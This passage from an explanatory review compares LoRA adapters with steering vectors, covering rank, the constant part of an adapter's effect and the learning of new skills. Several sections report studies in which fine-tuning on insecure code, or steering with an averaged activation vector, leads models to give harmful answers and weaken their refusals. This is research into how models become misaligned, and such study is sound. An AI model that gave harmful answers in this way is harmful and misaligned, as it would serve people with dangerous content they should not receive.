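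Turner and colleagues reported that the adapter's direction turned suddenly as misalignment appeared. In follow-up work, Rao and colleagues reproduced the misalignment, but the turns they saw in the adapter did not coincide with changes in behaviour. They also found that a few good examples seemed to realign the model almost at once, mainly because the good answers were longer. With answers of similar length, the realigned model could become misaligned again.

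Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, averaged the change in activations that training on insecure code had caused, and added this average to the original model as a steering vector. The steered model gave harmful answers in all 16 categories of harmful request that they tested. The effect grew with the vector's strength at first, then declined as the text became incoherent. These tests mostly measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, and Rao and colleagues saw no strong signal on one of them from models with emergent misalignment. Earlier research found that even random vectors can weaken refusals, so part of the effect may be unrelated to insecure code.

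### Rank and the existing direction

An adapter with very few directions may be more likely to use one the model already has. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights on insecure code at several ranks. The share of misaligned answers fell from 10.4 per cent at rank 1 to 7.4 at rank 8, 5.1 at rank 32 and 1.3 at rank 64, and was about 0.3 per cent with full fine-tuning. The change in activations also became less aligned with the misalignment direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.17 at rank 1, 0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 for full fine-tuning.

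Drake and Eberstadt think a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn insecure code as a separate skill and instead strengthens a general tendency that makes such code more likely, while a larger change can learn the narrow skill directly. The pattern doesn't hold everywhere: models with 7 and 14 billion weights had low rates of misalignment at every rank, and full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22 per cent of the larger model's answers misaligned. The study covers one model family and used only one run for some results.

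### Changing the strength

In the scaling experiments from the last section, Xu and colleagues got similar curves for trained weight changes, LoRA adapters and steering vectors. They multiplied each change by a factor m in one layer of Gemma 2 (9 billion weights) and one layer of Qwen2.5 (7 billion). The tasks were agreeing or disagreeing with psychopathic statements, showing a desire for power, and writing about ten concepts from AxBench.

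The preference score is Lₙ − Lₚ, the difference between the losses on an answer without the concept and one with it. The utility score uses the total probability of the two answers:

U = exp(−Lₚ) + exp(−Lₙ)

utility = ln(U / (1 − U))

The losses can be averaged per token so that long answers aren't penalized for their length. If Lₚ = 1 and Lₙ = 2, preference is 1, U is 0.503 and utility is 0.01. If a stronger push raises the losses to 2 and 4, preference doubles to 2, but U falls to 0.154 and utility to −1.71. The model now favours the concept more, although both sensible answers have become less likely. A fall in utility doesn't always mean incoherent text, because the model may have moved probability to a third good answer.

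To model the trade-off between preference and utility, Xu and colleagues multiply the effect of steering by a factor D(m), which falls as the activations leave the region that later layers can handle:

preference = (am + c) D(m) + b

utility = c′ D(m) + b′

The other letters are constants fitted to the data. For example, with a = 1, c = b = 0 and D(m) = 1/(1 + m²/4), preference is 0.8 at m = 1, 1.0 at m = 2 and 0.8 again at m = 4. With c′ = 5 and b′ = 0, utility at the same three points falls from 4 to 2.5 to 1. Beyond some point, steering harder reduces coherence without making the concept any stronger.

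The similar curves are weak evidence that the adapters add a constant vector, because multiplying an adapter by m scales whatever it adds to each input, and any large enough change will probably disrupt the later layers. The final scores are more informative. On the psychopathy task, with the same ordinary loss, trained vectors reached 97 per cent accuracy on both models and LoRA reached 99 to 100 per cent. On the AxBench concepts, Qwen2.5 scored 1.58 out of 2 with a trained vector and 1.32 with LoRA. So these tasks didn't require a change that depends on the input, whether or not the adapters made one.

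### Separating the constant part

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, measured how much of an adapter's effect is constant. If z is the input to an adapted matrix and μ is its average over many examples, the adapter adds

BAz = BAμ + BA(z − μ)

Leaving out the scaling, what the adapter adds is the sum of two terms. The first is the same for every input, and the second averages to zero. In the 2×2 example, the inputs (3, 5) and (1, 5) have the average (2, 5). The constant part is (0, 2) and the remaining parts are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the adapter adds (0, 3) for the first input and (0, 1) for the second. The average squared length of these additions is (9 + 1)/2 = 5. The squared length of the constant part is 4, which is 80 per cent of that average.

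They applied this to rank-8 adapters on 18 language models, with 17 tests of knowledge and reasoning and 9 other behaviours. On the 17 tests, the constant part had an average share of 89 per cent. Keeping only this part preserved 85 per cent of the adapter's improvement, while keeping only the input-dependent part preserved 61 per cent. Two other ways of removing the constant part preserved more than 61 per cent. The constant part is therefore usually enough for most of the improvement but often isn't necessary, because the two parts overlap in what they achieve.

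Gröger and colleagues also trained one constant vector per layer from scratch. Average accuracy on the 17 tests was 74.6 per cent with these vectors, 74.5 with rank-8 LoRA, 71.8 with full fine-tuning and 62.0 without training. The lower score for full fine-tuning suggests that these tests require little change to the model and are unlikely to show an advantage for methods that train more parameters.

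Even when the constant share is large, the constant part alone may not reproduce the adapter's full effect. When Gröger and colleagues replaced BA with an unrestricted matrix, the constant share rose from 90 to 95 per cent on a set of simpler behaviours. But on traits such as a fixed persona or language, the constant part alone preserved only 69 per cent of the improvement, compared with 87 per cent for LoRA.

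### Learning new skills

Most of this evidence comes from tasks where one concept, persona or way of answering suits every example, so a constant vector can select it for the whole task. Because the vector is the same for every input, any difference between the answers to two inputs has to come from computations the frozen model can already do. A skill that requires a new computation may need a change that depends on the input. Nobody has shown that a constant vector can replace long training on billions of tokens of code or a new language.

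Gröger and colleagues tested a letter cipher and a lookup table, arbitrary rules that the models could only learn from the training data. For these rules, the constant part of an adapter preserved 74 per cent of the adapter's improvement, less than for any other kind of behaviour. But constant vectors trained from scratch did as well as LoRA. These vectors had stored the table, and the model could already look things up in one. A vector can therefore add new knowledge to a model, so its success doesn't prove that the model already had all the knowledge it needed.

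On math problems, much of the benefit of the last layer's steering vector comes from its effect on the first word of the answer. When Sinii and colleagues added "To" to the end of each prompt instead, a Qwen2.5 model's accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from that vector. A single vector helped in most layers, but with ordinary random sampling, no single vector matched a full set of vectors in all layers.

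*Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) gives a clearer reason not to treat every adapter as a steering vector. In a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights, a rank-1 adapter recovered 73 to 90 per cent of full fine-tuning's performance on reasoning tests. But steering with the adapter's directions gave inconclusive results. The vectors had little visible effect until they were more than 50 times as large as normal activations, and then the model's output tended to be interrupted repeatedly by "Wait". The adapter may work by adding its directions at the right moments, which a constant vector cannot do.

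The narrow datasets in many of these studies may also make constant changes more likely. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 narrowly trained models and found a constant shift in activations even on the first five tokens of unrelated web text. Adding more of this shift made the models write text like their training data. Removing it made them worse on the training data but better on unrelated text, which suggests that they had overfitted to what all the examples had in common. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the shift, though it sometimes made the intended lesson harder to learn. Adapters trained on varied data may therefore behave much less like steering vectors.
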